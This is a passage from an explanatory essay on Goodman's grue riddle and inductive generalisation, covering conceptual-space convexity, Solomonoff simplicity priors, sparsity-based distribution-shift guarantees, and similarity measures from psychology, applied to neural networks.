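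Täljedal is right about grue. The convexity criterion can separate green from grue only after someone has chosen between hue and recoded hue as a dimension. The criterion is still useful once the dimensions are settled, because it excludes concepts such as "red or green".

### What could settle the dimensions

Gärdenfors thinks that the dimensions of colour, pitch and probably ordinary space are innate and partly wired into the nervous system. This explains why people use hue and never recoded hue, but it is less helpful as a reason to trust hue after 2030. The two scales agree on everything before 2030, so the similarity judgements people have made so far fit both equally well. The common expectation that a green leaf in 2040 will look like a green leaf today is already a projection of "green".

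Perception alone cannot determine which dimensions people use, because people also learn new ones. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that five-year-olds do not distinguish the volume of a liquid from its height in the glass and have to learn to do so. Newton separated mass from weight, although nothing in human psychology corresponds to that distinction. Physicists separated temperature from heat, although people mostly feel the heat that flows from an object into the skin. Gärdenfors considers introducing a dimension a much more advanced form of induction than forming a concept within a given space. The convexity criterion does not explain where dimensions come from, but he hoped that models of learning below the level of concepts, such as neural networks, would.

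A similar, older dispute concerns physical space. Some philosophers hold that space has a definite geometry, and others that people choose a geometry together with their conventions for measuring length. Even if people do choose, they can have good reasons for their choice, since some choices make the rest of physics much simpler. Likewise, hue fits the rest of science better than recoded hue does, as long as the rest of science isn't recoded too. This is a good reason to prefer hue, but it depends on extensive background knowledge and not on the shape of a region.

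Scholz asks whether the theory justifies people's inductions or merely describes them. He reconstructs the argument as saying that people project convex concepts, that these have been the most successful in reasoning, and that they have succeeded because they are natural. For Gärdenfors, a concept is natural to the extent that it serves creatures like us, whose minds evolved by dealing with the world. But natural selection sometimes favours unreliable reasoning. A hiker who mistakes boulders for bears will probably outlive one who makes the opposite mistake. Scholz thinks that science can correct such errors, but he notes that this reply relies on the success of science, which naturalness was supposed to explain. He concludes that the theory provides no justification beyond the fact that our inductions have worked.

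Scholz's remedy is to require that natural concepts also match a structure that exists independently of minds. Otherwise, he argues, the success of science would be a miracle. Gärdenfors had already written in 1990 that adding such mind-independent kinds to conceptual spaces would not improve our understanding. Scholz accepts that his addition gives no new way to tell natural concepts from unnatural ones in practice. It might explain why a good choice of concepts works, but it would not help someone choose between two rival concepts in a new situation.

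### Fragile glasses, red apples and optimal design

Täljedal's second objection applies even with ordinary dimensions. "Mortal" describes things that are alive at one time and dead at another. A plot of a living thing's state against time jumps from "alive" to "dead", much as grue jumps from green to blue. He draws similar figures for "fragile", with the force of an impact on one axis, and for "inflammable", with temperature. Yet all these predicates are projectable.

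The objection is much weaker if the dimension is the smallest impact that breaks a thing. Fragile things are then those with low values, and these values form an interval, which is convex. Täljedal's figure traces what happens to one glass under different impacts, whereas the criterion is about the region that all fragile things occupy. Still, the reply depends on choosing a dimension on which fragility is convex, and a defender of grue could do the same for grue.

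Täljedal also suggests that grue may be projectable. He says that to confirm that a glass is fragile, one has to observe it both whole and broken, and that one would likewise have to observe an emerald both before and after the date to confirm that it is grue. On this view, green emeralds do not yet support "All emeralds are grue". That may be a fair treatment of the variant in which stones change colour. But in Goodman's original version, a green emerald examined before *t* is already grue, so no second observation is needed.

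Concepts that span several domains raise a further difficulty. Hernández-Conde points out that apples can be red or green, so the colours of apples do not form a convex region even though "red" and "green" each do. Gärdenfors answered a similar objection about swans, which can be black or white, by saying that shape, not colour, represents the concept. This is plausible for swans, but without a rule for deciding which domains represent a concept, a defender could exclude any domain in which the concept's region is not convex.

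Partly because convexity is not sufficient, Douven and Gärdenfors (2019), in *What are natural concepts*, claim that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. A good system of concepts should be small enough to remember, informative, and learnable from few examples. Each concept should have a prototype that represents its members well, and different prototypes should be easy to tell apart. Some of these aims conflict, since a system with more concepts is more informative but harder to remember. Overall, things under the same concept should be as similar as possible, and things under different concepts as dissimilar as possible. "Non-black" does badly by this standard because it groups white, red and blue together.

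The linguist Terry Regier and colleagues had earlier turned this last idea into a score for systems of colour words. The score adds up the similarity of every pair of things within a category and the dissimilarity of every pair in different categories. Suppose there are four things, one green and one blue in 2020 and one green and one blue in 2040, and similarity is 1 for things of the same hue and 0 otherwise. The categories "green" and "blue" score 6 out of 6, because both pairs within a category are alike and all four pairs across categories differ. "Grue" and "bleen" score 2. With recoded hue, the only two things that count as alike are the green one in 2020 and the blue one in 2040. "Grue" and "bleen" then score 5, and "green" and "blue" score 3. Optimal design therefore improves on convexity as an account of which concepts people find natural, but it too depends on a measure of similarity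 that it does not supply.

### Convexity inside neural networks

Each layer of a trained neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in that layer's space. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured whether the points that a network assigns to one class form a convex region.

In the last layer of a typical classifier, the classes always form convex regions. The classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the numbers in that layer, then picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat, and every class is convex by the same argument as for prototypes. This is true whatever the network has learned to predict. If it has learned "cat XOR pixel colour" instead of "cat", the cases it classifies as cats still form a convex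 region in the last layer, because the earlier layers have in effect done the recoding. Convexity in the last layer therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the intended concept, and the informative measurements are those of earlier layers.

Tětková and colleagues used two scores. For the Euclidean score, they sampled pairs of points from the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair, and passed these through the rest of the network. The score is the share of these points that the network assigned to that class. The graph score allows for data that lie on a curved surface. They linked each data point to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two members of a class, and counted how many points along the path belonged to that class.

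They tested five networks, each first trained without class labels and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on a labelled task:

| Data | Classes |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the ImageNet collection | 1,000 kinds of object |
| Wrist-sensor readings from 152 people | 4 levels of activity |
| 30,000 recordings of spoken digits | 10 digits |
| About 18,000 newsgroup posts | 20 topics |
| 17,092 images of blood cells | 8 cell types |

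To get class predictions before fine-tuning, they trained a simple classifier on the last layer without changing the network. In all five networks, convexity was well above the level that random labels would give. For the graph score, that level is roughly one divided by the number of classes, or 5 per cent for the newsgroups. Fine-tuning generally raised convexity further. The two scores had a correlation of 0.57, so they measure related but different things.

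The researchers also compared each class's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall afterwards, which is the share of its members that the network labels correctly. The correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score. Tětková and colleagues call this a strong association, but correlations of that size account for only about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in recall. When the work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Jensen (2025) wrote in *Peeking inside AI brains*, an article from the Technical University of Denmark, that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn a specialist task. The 2023 figures support a weak tendency at most. They also cover only performance on the same kind of data used for fine-tuning, so they do not show whether convex classes carry over better to out-of-distribution cases.

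In a follow-up study, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) compared convexity in transformer-based image networks with human judgements of similarity. The judgements came from a task in which people see three objects and pick the odd one out. A network agrees with people to the extent that its distances single out the same object. Convexity and agreement with people were correlated, and adjusting a network's space to increase agreement could also make its classes more convex. Agreement was highest in the middle layers. In the higher layers, the 2024 version of the paper reports that the correlation was sometimes strongly positive and sometimes strongly negative. The researchers suggest that the difference may depend on the training objective, the architecture or the training data. A network can therefore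 have convex classes in a space whose distances do not match people's similarity judgements.

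## Simplicity and dependence on few features

Convexity and optimal design both need a measure of similarity that someone supplies in advance. An older reply to Goodman works without such a measure, using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. On this view, the razor excludes grue because grue is more complicated than green. Goodman answered that complexity depends on the language, since "green" has the longer definition for people who start with "grue" and "bleen". Computer scientists have since worked out how large this dependence can be.

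### How much a change of language can matter

A universal programming language can express any computation. In such a language, the complexity of a hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces its predictions. Given two universal languages with different basic terms, a programmer can write an interpreter in either language that runs programs written in the other. Putting the interpreter in front of a program translates it and adds only the interpreter's length, which is the same for every hypothesis. By this argument, called the invariance theorem, the complexities of a hypothesis in the two languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the hypothesis.

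A grue-speaker, for example, needs to define "green" only once. If the definition takes 200 bits, a theory of minerals that mentions green 10,000 times becomes about 200 bits longer, not two million. For a large theory, the extra 200 bits hardly matter. But "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" are both short, and the constant can easily exceed the difference in their lengths.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed turning program lengths into probabilities. In a simple version of his method, a hypothesis whose shortest program has *L* bits gets an initial weight proportional to 2^(−*L*), and the learner drops each hypothesis that an observation contradicts. If the green hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the grue one in our language, the odds in favour of green are 2²⁰, or about a million, to one. In a language where the grue hypothesis is 20 bits shorter, grue is favoured by the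 same odds. Every emerald examined before *t* fits both hypotheses, so these observations don't change the odds in either language.

*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) shows that this problem is general. For any finite set of hypotheses that fit a finite set of observations, one can find a universal language that puts the hypotheses in any chosen order of length. This is possible because a language is a computable way of matching strings to hypotheses, and one can always rearrange finitely many of the matches. Muhlstein also argues that no language is simplest in itself. Whichever language one starts from, the others seem more complex because they need an interpreter.

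The method still guarantees a limit on total losses. A learner loses one bit when it gives a probability of one half to what happens, and more when it gives a lower probability. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−*L*), the learner loses at most *L* bits more than someone who knew the truth from the start, over a sequence of any length. A learner who favours grue by a million to one will lose about 20 bits on the first green emerald dug up after *t*, and will then drop the grue hypothesis. This guarantee is good for a learner that makes many predictions and can tolerate a few bad ones, but much less useful to one that has to get the first case after *t* right.

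### Universal induction from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative. They point out that any probability distribution can be described as a preference for simplicity, because there is always a code that gives the most likely items the shortest descriptions. They propose favouring hypotheses that are accessible from the learner's "information vantage point", which is all the information the learner already has. For instance, the text of *Hamlet* is long to write out, but someone with an internet connection can specify it with a one-line download command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title.

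In the formal version, the learner is a universal computer that can also look things up in a store of existing information, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. It runs Solomonoff's method over programs that can use the store. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a bound on how much better any rival predictor can do:

loss of the universal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the store, plus a constant.

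A rival program can therefore do much better than the universal predictor only if its code already contains part of the answer. There is also a proof that no short program can reliably generate such information, even with access to random numbers. So an engineer cannot expect to beat the universal predictor by writing a cleverer program from the same information.

"Green" is more accessible to us than "grue", since dictionaries and physics textbooks use colour words and wavelengths. Accessibility is close to Goodman's entrenchment, although it depends on everything on record and not just past predictions. Like entrenchment, it does not guarantee that emeralds found after *t* will be green. If they turned out to be blue, the bound would still hold, and the program that had predicted blue would count as having contained information about the data, though nobody could have known this beforehand.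 Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the universal predictor will be accurate, only that no realistic alternative will be substantially better.

No computer can run the method exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output, but real systems might approximate it. The evidence Ebtekar and colleagues cite includes a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues about wide neural networks. A wide network with randomly set parameters is disproportionately likely to compute something that a much narrower network could also compute. A random setting that fits the training data is therefore likely to match a fairly small network. It is unknown whether this preference extends to short programs in general, or what effect it has under the training methods engineers actually use.

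### Sparse hypotheses

Aaronson and colleagues measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the number of input features it depends on. Each case is a list of *n* features, and a hypothesis is *k*-sparse if its prediction depends on at most *k* of them. They model grue with two features, the time and whether the stone is an emerald (1) or a sapphire (0). The learner predicts whether the stone is green (1) or blue (0). The ordinary hypothesis, that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, is 1-sparse because it depends only on the type of stone. The grue hypothesis swaps the colours from a certain date on, so it also depends on the time and is not 1-sparse.

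Giving the grue hypothesis a short name doesn't make it sparser, because its predictions still depend on two features. Sparsity therefore stays the same when the vocabulary changes but the features don't.

The main theorem also uses a measure of how flexible a class of hypotheses is, called the VC-dimension after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule in a class labels points inside some interval on a line "yes" and points outside it "no". These rules can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points "yes, no, yes", so the class has a VC-dimension of 2.

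Let *d* be the VC-dimension of the rules the learner may apply to any *k* chosen features. Suppose the true rule is one of these *k*-sparse hypotheses, and the learner sees *m* random training cases, where

*m* ≥ *C* · (*d* + *k* log *n*)/*ε* · log(1/(*δε*))

and *C* is a fixed constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every *k*-sparse hypothesis in the class that fits all the training cases has an error of at most *ε*, and not only on the training distribution. The same limit holds on any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that the hypothesis or the true rule uses. There are at most 2*k* such features. Their joint distribution has to match, so the features must occur in the same combinations equally often. All other features may change in any way whatever.

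The proof first bounds the error on the training distribution. There are at most *n^k* ways to choose the *k* features, so the full class is a union of at most *n^k* copies of a class with VC-dimension *d*. Aaronson and colleagues show that such a union has a VC-dimension of at most 4*d* + 10*k* ln *n*. By the standard theorem from the 1980s, every hypothesis in the union that fits enough training cases is nearly always right on the training distribution. The proof then extends this result to the test distribution. Whether a hypothesis agrees with the true rule on a given case depends only on the features that either of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and test, the probability of disagreement is also the same.

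The term *k* log *n* is there because the learner does not know in advance which features matter. It is small even with a million features, but *d* may not be. The table uses natural logarithms and compares rules that put a threshold on a weighted sum of the chosen features with rules that can be any function of *k* yes/no features.

| Features used (*k*) | *k* log *n* for a million features | *d* for weighted sums | *d* for arbitrary rules |
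|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 414 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 |

Doubling the number of features to two million adds only about 2 to the first figure of 41. Finding 30 relevant features among a million therefore takes little data, but learning an arbitrary rule on those 30 takes a lot, so the theorem is useful for larger *k* only if the rules are also restricted in form.

The theorem does not rule out the XOR hypothesis in the red pixel example. With *k* = 2, "cat" and "cat XOR pixel colour" are both in the class and both fit the training photographs. The guarantee covers "cat" on photographs with yellow pixels, because neither "cat" nor the true rule uses the pixel, but it excludes the XOR hypothesis, which uses a feature whose distribution has changed. An engineer who knows which features a trained system uses could therefore work out where to distrust it. But the distribution of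 the features used by the true rule also has to stay the same, and the engineer may not know what those features are. Suppose a drug works in adults but not in children, and all the training cases are adults. A hypothesis that ignores age will fit those cases perfectly and fail on children, and the guarantee does not apply because the drug's effect depends on age.

### Partial overlap and older bounds

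Training and test distributions rarely match exactly, even on the relevant features. Aaronson and colleagues handle this with the weight ratio, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues defined in 2012. It is the smallest ratio (strictly, the greatest lower bound) of training probability to test probability among all events with a test probability of at least *ε*. If people over 80 make up 2 per cent of the training cases and 20 per cent of the test cases, and nothing else differs, the weight ratio is 0.1, and a mistake confined to people over 80 is ten times rarer in training than in the test.

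If the ratio on the relevant features is at least *r*, the theorem still holds with *rε* in place of *ε* in the formula for *m*. A ratio of 0.1 requires slightly more than ten times as many training cases. If some test cases have combinations of relevant features that never occurred in training, the ratio is 0 and there is no guarantee.

Starting in 2006, Ben-David and other researchers in domain adaptation proved bounds for such shifts. These bounds limit the test error to the training error plus a discrepancy term, which measures how well hypotheses in the class can distinguish the two distributions. In the red pixel example, a hypothesis that depends only on the pixel distinguishes them perfectly. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the discrepancy is then as large as possible, so the bound guarantees nothing.

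A bound of this kind could hardly be tighter here, because it adds the same discrepancy term for every hypothesis in the class, including the XOR hypothesis, which has no training errors and is always wrong in the test. The sparsity theorem avoids the problem by setting a separate condition for each hypothesis, according to the features it uses. It can apply even when the total variation distance between the distributions is 1, the maximum. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

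A version of this result covers noisy labels, where there may be no sparse hypothesis that is always right. Let *opt* be the lowest training error of any hypothesis in the class, and let *λ* be the lowest sum of training and test error for a single hypothesis. A hypothesis with the lowest possible error on a large enough training sample then has a test error of at most (*opt* + *λ*)/*r* + *ε*. If *opt* is 5 per cent and *λ* is 11 per cent, this bound is 16 per cent plus *ε* when the relevant features match exactly (*r* = 1). At *r* = 0.1 it is over 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out. Calculating *λ* requires labels from the test distribution, so in practice one has to assume that some sparse hypothesis has low error on both the training and test distributions.

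### Low-dimensional subspaces

How sparse a rule is depends on how the data record the features. Suppose a label depends only on a quantity *a*, but two sensors record *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The rule is 1-sparse in terms of *a* and *b*, but it needs both sensor readings, because *a* is half their sum. The first layer of a neural network often mixes its inputs in the same way.

Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to subspace juntas. A *k*-subspace junta is a function whose output depends only on *k* weighted sums of the inputs. As before, the guarantee requires the training and test distributions to match on the weighted sums that the hypothesis and the true rule use, but they may differ in every other direction.

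If the second step may be any function, the VC-dimension is infinite. It can be infinite even when the second step is one fixed function, such as one that returns 1 when the whole-number part of the sum is odd. Very precise weights can encode any string of labels in the binary digits of a single number, and the function can then read them off one at a time. Aaronson and colleagues get a finite bound by requiring the second step to combine a limited number of polynomial inequalities, which still allows many standard neural networks. The bound grows with *k* times *n*, so for three weighted sums of a million features the main term is 3 million, compared with 41 for three features. They show that growth in proportion to *n* is unavoidable.

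### Income in California and Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also tested the idea on data from the 2024 American Community Survey, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained on 81,451 people in California and tested on 58,797 in Texas. The data had 711 columns, of which 287 came from the features usually used for this task, and many of the rest were presumably irrelevant. They used logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the columns, and added a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. They tried 17 penalty strengths, each on five random splits of the Californian data. The table gives the accuracy for some of these strengths, in per cent, averaged over the two income classes.

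| Average number of columns used | California (held-out people) | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 449 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| 672 | 87.7 | 82.9 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

Accuracy in Texas was highest when the models used about 102 columns and fell by more than nine points as they used more, while accuracy in California hardly changed. At around 100 columns, the models also began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. This fits the theory, but Aaronson and colleagues call it only an association. They compared the columns one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns joint distributions. They also did not know which features the true rule uses.

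The number of columns may not explain the whole decline. Between the last two rows, accuracy in Texas drops by 5.6 points with only 30 more columns. A weaker penalty also lets the remaining weights grow, which probably accounts for part of the loss. The gain from sparsity over ordinary practice was also modest. An engineer who chose the penalty by accuracy on the held-out Californians would have picked the 449-column model, which was only about half a point less accurate in Texas than the best one.

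### The choice of features

The argument against grue works because one of the two features is whether the stone is an emerald. Suppose the data instead record a feature *s*, which is 1 for emeralds and 0 for sapphires before the switch date, and the reverse from then on. The grue hypothesis is then "green if *s* is 1", which is 1-sparse, while the ordinary hypothesis needs both *s* and the time. This is the same move as recoding the hue dimension of a conceptual space. Aaronson and colleagues' result therefore depends on their initial assumption that the world comes to a learner through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels.

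The subspace version does not remove the difficulty. It allows for features that are weighted sums of other features, and *s* is not a weighted sum of the time and the kind of stone. It can even lose the original advantage of green. Measure time in years since 2000, let it run from 0 up to 100, and put the switch at 30. Now add 100 to the time if the stone is an emerald:

| Stone and year | Sum | Colour on the grue hypothesis |
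|---|---|---|
| Sapphire, 2020 | 20 | Blue |
| Sapphire, 2040 | 40 | Green |
| Emerald, 2020 | 120 | Green |
| Emerald, 2040 | 140 | Blue |

The grue hypothesis is equivalent to "green if the sum is at least 30 and less than 130", so it depends on a single weighted sum, like the ordinary hypothesis. A learner that only preferred hypotheses with fewer weighted sums would have no reason to choose between the two. It would need a further preference, such as one for rules with one threshold over rules with two.

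For image classifiers, sparsity can favour the wrong hypothesis. In the red pixel example, "cat or dog" is a single feature, but a camera records only pixels, and recognising a cat takes many of them. If the top-left pixel were red in every training photograph of a cat and yellow in every training photograph of a dog, the sparsest hypothesis would depend only on that pixel. Sparsity picks out the intended concept only if the features already include something close to it.

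### Restricting the features to what one can measure

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, proposes a way to limit the choice of features. He starts with a trick that makes any theory look simple. If a theory consists of the equations *A* = 0 and *B* = 0, one can define Ξ as *A*² + *B*² and write the theory as Ξ = 0. The number of hypotheses is therefore useless as a measure of simplicity unless something restricts which quantities a theory may treat as basic.

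He requires a theory to list the quantities it assumes people can measure directly, and a single direct measurement to give a convex range of values. For example, a thermometer reading can mean 20 degrees give or take 1, but not "about 20 or about 30". The complexity of a theory is then the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation. An equivalent formulation must have the same logical content and allow the same measurements with the same precision. This normally excludes Ξ = 0, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with a convex range of error.

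Suppose a miner finds a green emerald close to *t*, with a clock that may be a few minutes out. In terms of colour and time, the measurement gives one compact range. In terms of grue and bleen, the range splits in two, because the emerald is grue if the miner found it before *t* and bleen otherwise. Scorzato concludes that grue can be measured only indirectly, with a colour meter and a clock. A theory that uses grue has to define it from other quantities, which makes the theory longer.

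In reply to the objection that someone could build a device that detects grue directly, Scorzato argues that such a device would either have wider ranges of error, which makes the theory less accurate, or respond to some new physical quantity. In the second case, the theory would have to add that quantity to the ordinary ones, because it must still describe the objects that stay green after *t*. People can choose which words to treat as basic, but that choice doesn't change which quantities their instruments respond to.

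This improves on convexity as a general test of concepts. Scorzato requires it only of direct measurements and only within their small ranges of error, so theoretical concepts such as the wave function of a quark need not pass. However, the argument relies on present physical laws still holding at *t*, and the readings of colour meters so far fit recoded hue as well as they fit hue. Scorzato would not see this as an objection, because he wants to describe how scientists choose between theories. He thinks that asking him to show that their choices will succeed returns to Hume's older problem of induction. He says that nobody has published a counterexample to his description, although the supporting case studies he lists are all his own.

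The restriction also helps less with ordinary proxies than with grue. A camera records the water behind a bird as directly as it records the bird, so the restriction allows a theory of the training photographs based only on the water, and that theory may well be shorter than one based on the bird.

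## How a measure of similarity is chosen

A learner whose training photographs show ducks on ponds and hens on grass needs a way to decide whether a duck on grass is more like the ducks or the hens. A similarity measure is a function that measures how alike two cases are, and so how far the learner should extend what it knows about the first to the second. Quine explained projectability by similarity, but he conceded that a general notion of similarity has dubious scientific standing.

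### Why counting shared properties fails

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that every pair of things shares the same number of properties, if any way of grouping things counts as a property. Counting shared properties then can't show that some pairs are more similar than others. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count the duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

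Suppose the world contains only two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. If we identify a predicate with the set of things it applies to, there are eight predicates. One applies to nothing, three to a single bird, three to two birds, and one to all three. The swans share exactly two of these, the one that applies to just A and B and the one that applies to all three. But A and D also share two, and so do B and D.

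*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) notes that any two things in a world of *n* things share 2^(*n*−2) predicates. Each predicate is treated as the set of things it applies to, and a set that contains both things can include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2. Subtracting the predicates that apply to only one of the two still doesn't make any pair more similar than another, because every pair has the same number of those too. In a world of just A, B and D, for example, two predicates apply to A but not to B, and two apply to A but not to D.

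Similarity depends on which properties one counts, or on how much weight each one gets. It is reasonable to say that most of these sets aren't real properties, since nobody would describe a bird as "either swan A or the duckling". If only "white" and "long-necked" count, the swans are more like each other than like the duckling. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* proposes giving more weight to a predicate if a shorter program can generate the set of things it applies to. This weighting breaks the tie between pairs, but for a handful of birds the choice of programming language could decide the result, as it could for green and grue.

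Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the ugly duckling and Goodman's grue as cases of a single theorem. Both problems arise when every way of grouping things counts equally.

### Goodman's case against similarity

Goodman used the same count in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), where he argued that calling two things similar means nothing definite until someone says in what respects they are similar. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may group suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Or suppose one glass holds water, a second hydrochloric acid, and a third water with red dye. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

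The way people classify everyday objects also changes with context. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) cites the linguist William Labov's finding that people may call the same vessel a cup, a bowl or a vase, depending on whether the setting suggests soup or flowers.

Once someone names the respect, Goodman argued, talk of similarity becomes superfluous. To say that two suitcases are similar in both weighing 20 kilograms is just to say that both weigh 20 kilograms. This is right for a single respect. Comparisons that involve several respects also need weights, and here a similarity measure does some work. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, gives a simple form:

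distance between *a* and *b* = *w*₁|*x*₁(*a*) − *x*₁(*b*)| + … + *w*ₙ|*x*ₙ(*a*) − *x*ₙ(*b*)|,

where *x*₁(*a*) is the value of the first property for *a*, and *w*₁ is that property's weight. Take a 10-kilogram suitcase going to Rome, an 11-kilogram one going to Oslo and a 20-kilogram one going to Rome. Let each kilogram of difference count 1. If a difference in destination counts 5, the first suitcase is at distance 6 from the Oslo one and 10 from the other Rome one. If it counts 20, the distances are 21 and 10, and the nearest neighbour changes. Otsuka stresses that one has to settle the relevant properties before one can measure anything.

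Goodman's fifth stricture on similarity concerns induction. Wherever the next measurement falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones, so the future will always resemble the past in some way. Goodman suspected that people's inductive practice determines which similarities count, rather than the reverse. If so, appealing to similarity can't justify projecting "green". Writing down a similarity measure is still useful, because it makes the choice precise enough for others to test.

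### Judgements people make

Psychologists often derive a measure of similarity from people's judgements by multidimensional scaling. Scholz (2025) describes the usual procedure in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*. Researchers ask people how similar pairs of things are, such as patches of colour. A program then places the patches in a space so that the distances fit the judgements as closely as possible, and reports the remaining misfit, called stress. Three patches fit on a line if people rate red and yellow as twice as far apart as either is from orange, but they need a plane if people rate all three pairs as equally far apart. The program doesn't label the axes, so the researchers have to interpret them afterwards, for instance as hue or brightness.

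In 1987, the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law of generalisation in such a space. When people or animals learn that one thing has a property, their tendency to expect it of another falls exponentially with the distance *d* between the two, in proportion to *e*^(−*μd*) for some constant *μ*. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* lists data that fit this law, including confusions between speech sounds, between circles of different sizes, and between hues (in both people and pigeons). Most of these stimuli are very simple, but *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) tested the law on natural images with 605,019 human judgements, and it held there too.

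Shepard also gave a reason for the law. Suppose a property holds throughout some interval on a dimension, and the learner knows only that the interval contains *a*. If the interval has length *s* and *a* lies at a random position in it, the probability that it also contains a point at distance *d* from *a* is 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *s* is less than *d*. The learner's expectation is the average of this probability over the possible lengths. If the learner gives length *s* the probability density *μ*²*se*^(−*μs*), the average is exactly *e*^(−*μd*), and many other densities give something close to it.

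Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, argues that the law's exponential shape follows from a requirement any reasonable perceptual scale meets, namely that moving the scale's zero point makes no real difference. Data can still contradict the law, since one set of distances has to fit all the pairs. But if Frank is right, the law provides little of the information a learner needs about which things are close together. For example, it gives no reason to prefer hue to recoded hue.

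Shepard's account starts from a single example. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it to several in 2001, as *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) explains. They assumed that examples are drawn at random from the things a concept covers, so each member of a narrow concept is more likely to be drawn than each member of a wide one. Consistent with this, people generalise more narrowly as they see more examples.

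The same principle can mislead a learner. Suppose one cat photograph in ten has a red top-left pixel, and the learner is unsure whether the concept is "cat" or "cat with a red pixel". Each red-pixel photograph is ten times as probable under the narrow concept, so three of them favour it by 1,000 to 1. This inference is good if the trainers sampled at random from the intended concept, but wrong if all the photographs came from one faulty camera. More photographs from that camera would then make the learner more confident in the wrong concept.

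Goodman doubted that laboratory results could settle how similar things are. Middle C, for example, is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but many listeners hear the two Cs as nearly the same note. Goodman thought that laboratory scales create a standard of similarity at least as much as they discover one. An engineer who adopts such a scale is therefore adopting a standard that depends on the conditions of the experiment and the people who took part in it.

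### Shared and distinctive features

A distance is the same in both directions, but people's judgements often aren't. In experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky, people typically judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Likewise, as *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) mentions, people find a portrait more like its sitter than the sitter is like the portrait. Tversky built his contrast model of 1977 to allow for such asymmetries. It describes each thing by a set of features, *A* for the thing *a* and *B* for *b*, and defines

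similarity of *a* to *b* = *θf*(features in both) − *αf*(features only in *A*) − *βf*(features only in *B*).

Here *f* measures how much a set of features matters, and *θ*, *α* and *β* are non-negative weights. The asymmetry appears when *α* and *β* differ. Suppose someone knows of four features that North Korea and China share, one that only North Korea has and ten that only China has, and let *f* count them. Let *θ* be 1, *α* 0.5 and *β* 0.1, so that features unique to the first country in the comparison matter more. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 5 − 0.1 = −1.1.

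Asymmetries also affect which properties people project. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2020), in *Category-based induction in conceptual spaces*, review experiments in which people judged how strongly a fact about one kind of animal supports the same claim about another. Similarity was the most robust guide. People thought that a property of ostriches was more likely to hold of emus than of blue jays. But they also thought that "cows have enzyme E" supports "otters have enzyme E" better than the reverse, because cows are more typical mammals. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors explain this asymmetry by including each animal's distance from the mammal prototype. Asymmetric judgements are therefore compatible with a similarity space, but they show that the distance between the two animals isn't the only factor.

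The contrast model also accounts for context. When people compare European countries, they pay little attention to the fact that all of them are European. If the experimenter adds a country from another continent, that feature begins to matter. Adding training photographs with a yellow top-left pixel would likewise make the colour of that pixel matter.

The model doesn't supply the features or the function *f*. If *f* counted every possible predicate equally, the ugly duckling theorem would apply and every pair would get the same score, so someone has to decide which features to list. The model clearly improved on earlier descriptions of people's judgements, but a supporter of grue could still list "grue" as a feature and give it a large weight.

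### The learner's own measure

A neural network extends what it learns about one case to others whether or not anyone has chosen a similarity measure for it. Let *f*(*x*) now be the network's output for case *x*. Training adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time to reduce the error on the current case. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much the output for *x* would change with a small increase in each parameter. A small training step on *x* changes the output for another case *x*′ by approximately

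−(step size) × (slope of the error at *f*(*x*)) × *K*(*x*, *x*′), where *K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*x*′).

The function *K* is called a kernel. It is large when the same parameters affect both outputs in the same direction, so correcting one output also moves the other. When it is negative, raising the output for *x* lowers the output for *x*′.

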